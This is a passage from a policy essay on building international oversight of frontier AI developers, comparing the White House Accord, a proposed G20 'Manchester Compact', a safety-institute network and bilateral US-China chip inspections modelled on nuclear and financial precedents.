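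The Accord's main advantage is speed. Six leading developers are due to have outside auditors three months after signing, while a new public inspectorate would first need a law, a budget and staff. The White House may also strengthen the Accord. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that President Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, and *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that officials are considering making the framework binding. If the board could choose the auditors, read their findings and publish a summary, the Accord would be much closer to public inspection, though foreign governments would still have only an American assurance about American companies.

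### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring more governments together when it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November 2026. The compact would commit countries to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

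The G20 is a promising place to try to create an AI agency because its members include the United States, China and the European Union. But it works by consensus, so either the United States or China could weaken the text of a declaration, and its declarations are not legally binding. It also has no permanent staff to carry out checks.

Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is defensible because a medium-sized country that acts alone may only persuade companies to launch their models elsewhere. But Britain would be asking other countries to accept independent checks that its own law does not require. A law giving its AI Security Institute access to frontier models would make the request more credible and give British inspectors practice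 before they tried to inspect anyone abroad.

The table sets out the main institutions, their legal force and what each would most need before it could do an agency's work.

| Institution | Main jobs | Legal force | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Shared science | Founded by a General Assembly resolution; its findings bind nobody | Access to company systems |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion among all countries | No power to make binding rules | Consent to inspection |
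| WAICO | Sharing technology and skills | An agreement among its signatories | Consent to inspection |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Joint tests and common methods | Voluntary cooperation | A right of access to company systems |
| European Commission | Standards, reports, evaluations and fines | Binding on developers that sell models in the EU | Consent to inspection by governments outside the EU |
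| White House Accord | Internal safety teams, hired auditors and board reviews | Voluntary | Consequences for refusal |
| Manchester Compact | Oversight, disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use | A proposal; G20 declarations are not binding | Consequences for refusal |

### Growing an agency from technical cooperation

One way to build an agency is to give the existing network harder jobs, much as Belfield recommends. There is a precedent in finance. At their London summit in April 2009, during the financial crisis, G20 leaders turned an informal forum of regulators and central bankers into the Financial Stability Board. The board is not based on a treaty and cannot bind its members, but they agree to let one another review how they regulate banks and markets. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, provides its office and most of its money.

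An AI board could begin the same way, with the safety institutes as its technical staff. The G20 could ask them to agree on a common set of tests, publish the results and review one another's work. A Japanese evaluator might then spend a month at the British institute, repeating a sample of its tests on a new model. This would not require a new treaty, and mistakes would be easy to correct.

Most safety institutes have no legal power to access AI developers' systems, so a reviewer might find only that a company had declined to take part. Bank regulators could review one another because each already had the legal power to examine its own banks. Before similar reviews could work for AI, each member would have to pass a law like the relevant part of the EU's AI Act. The board would also need a funder, preferably one with no shares in an AI company.

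China's absence from the network is also a problem. The G20 could invite China to join the board as an equal, but American and Chinese officials would then have to share tests for dangerous abilities, and a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon is partly a guide to building one. They could start with less sensitive work, such as agreeing on how to measure the compute used in a training run or on a common form for reporting accidents.

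### Starting with the United States and China

The alternative is to begin with the United States and China, which have about nine-tenths of the computing performance in the world's AI clusters. Brazil and Argentina once did something similar. Both had nuclear plants outside full international safeguards, and each worried about what the other was doing. In 1991 they created a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. The same year they signed an agreement with the IAEA that made their two-country arrangement part of the global system.

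American and Chinese inspectors could start by counting the chips in a few declared data centres on each side. If that worked, the two governments could add power meters and checks on training runs, and eventually open the arrangement to other countries. They would not have to wait for almost 200 other governments to agree on a treaty.

Consent to inspection is missing. When Brazil and Argentina accepted inspections, they had recently returned to civilian rule, wanted better relations, and had no bombs to give up. The United States and China are competing for a technology that both consider vital to their security. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua reported that Guterres made the same demand at the Security Council two years later. But the 2024 agreement was one sentence long, and neither country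 let the other check its compliance.

Two countries can at least enforce an agreement without needing a court or facing a veto. If China or the United States turned inspectors away, the other could stop observing its own limits. This threat would deter cheating only if inspectors could detect it in time, and if each side gained more from the other's restraint than it lost from its own.

Other countries would object to two powers writing the rules. Guterres warned in Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon was already concentrated in two countries and a few companies. The United States and China could address some of these objections by letting the UN panel see the inspection results and by offering other countries computing power in return for joining later.

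### Keeping several bodies

A third option is to leave most of the existing bodies separate and add only what they lack. Their jobs call for different members. Scientists need independence from the governments that inspectors rely on for access. A fund for computing power should include as many countries as possible, but an inspectorate could start with the handful where companies train frontier models.

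Separation also avoids a conflict of interest in the dual mandate. An agency that promotes AI may hesitate to report a member whose cooperation it needs for its next project. Separation also means that one government could not end the whole system by withdrawing. The UN panel could still publish its reports if the United States left the safety-institute network.

However, separate bodies can compete when they should cooperate. Oweke, drawing on his time as a negotiator, describes UN organizations fighting over mandates and lobbying governments as donations shrink. Governments had not wanted the UN's digital office to run the scientific panel's secretariat alone, and the office now coordinates it with staff from two other UN bodies. Rival groups of countries could also endorse different safety tests, and a company would prefer the easiest.

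In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, many bodies took an interest but none had a duty to establish all the facts. A single agency might have closed that gap, but so could a rule naming a lead investigator for any accident that crosses a border. Aviation has such a rule in an international convention. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was built and registered have a right to take part.

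The most obvious addition would be a small inspectorate that counts chips, examines declared training runs and confirms that outside evaluators got the access they were promised. The safety institutes could choose the tests, and the UN panel could explain the results to governments without their own experts.

This arrangement would still carry no penalty for refusing inspection. If a company kept inspectors out, the inspectorate could report it, but the other bodies might each wait for another to act. Governments could agree in advance that such a report would lead their regulators to suspend sales of the company's models until inspectors got in. The European Commission can already order a model off the EU market. A ban in Europe and a few other large markets would probably be enough to make a company comply if it were acting on its own. But if the American or Chinese government had told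 the company to keep inspectors out, the ban would start a trade dispute with one of the two countries whose cooperation the inspectorate needed most.
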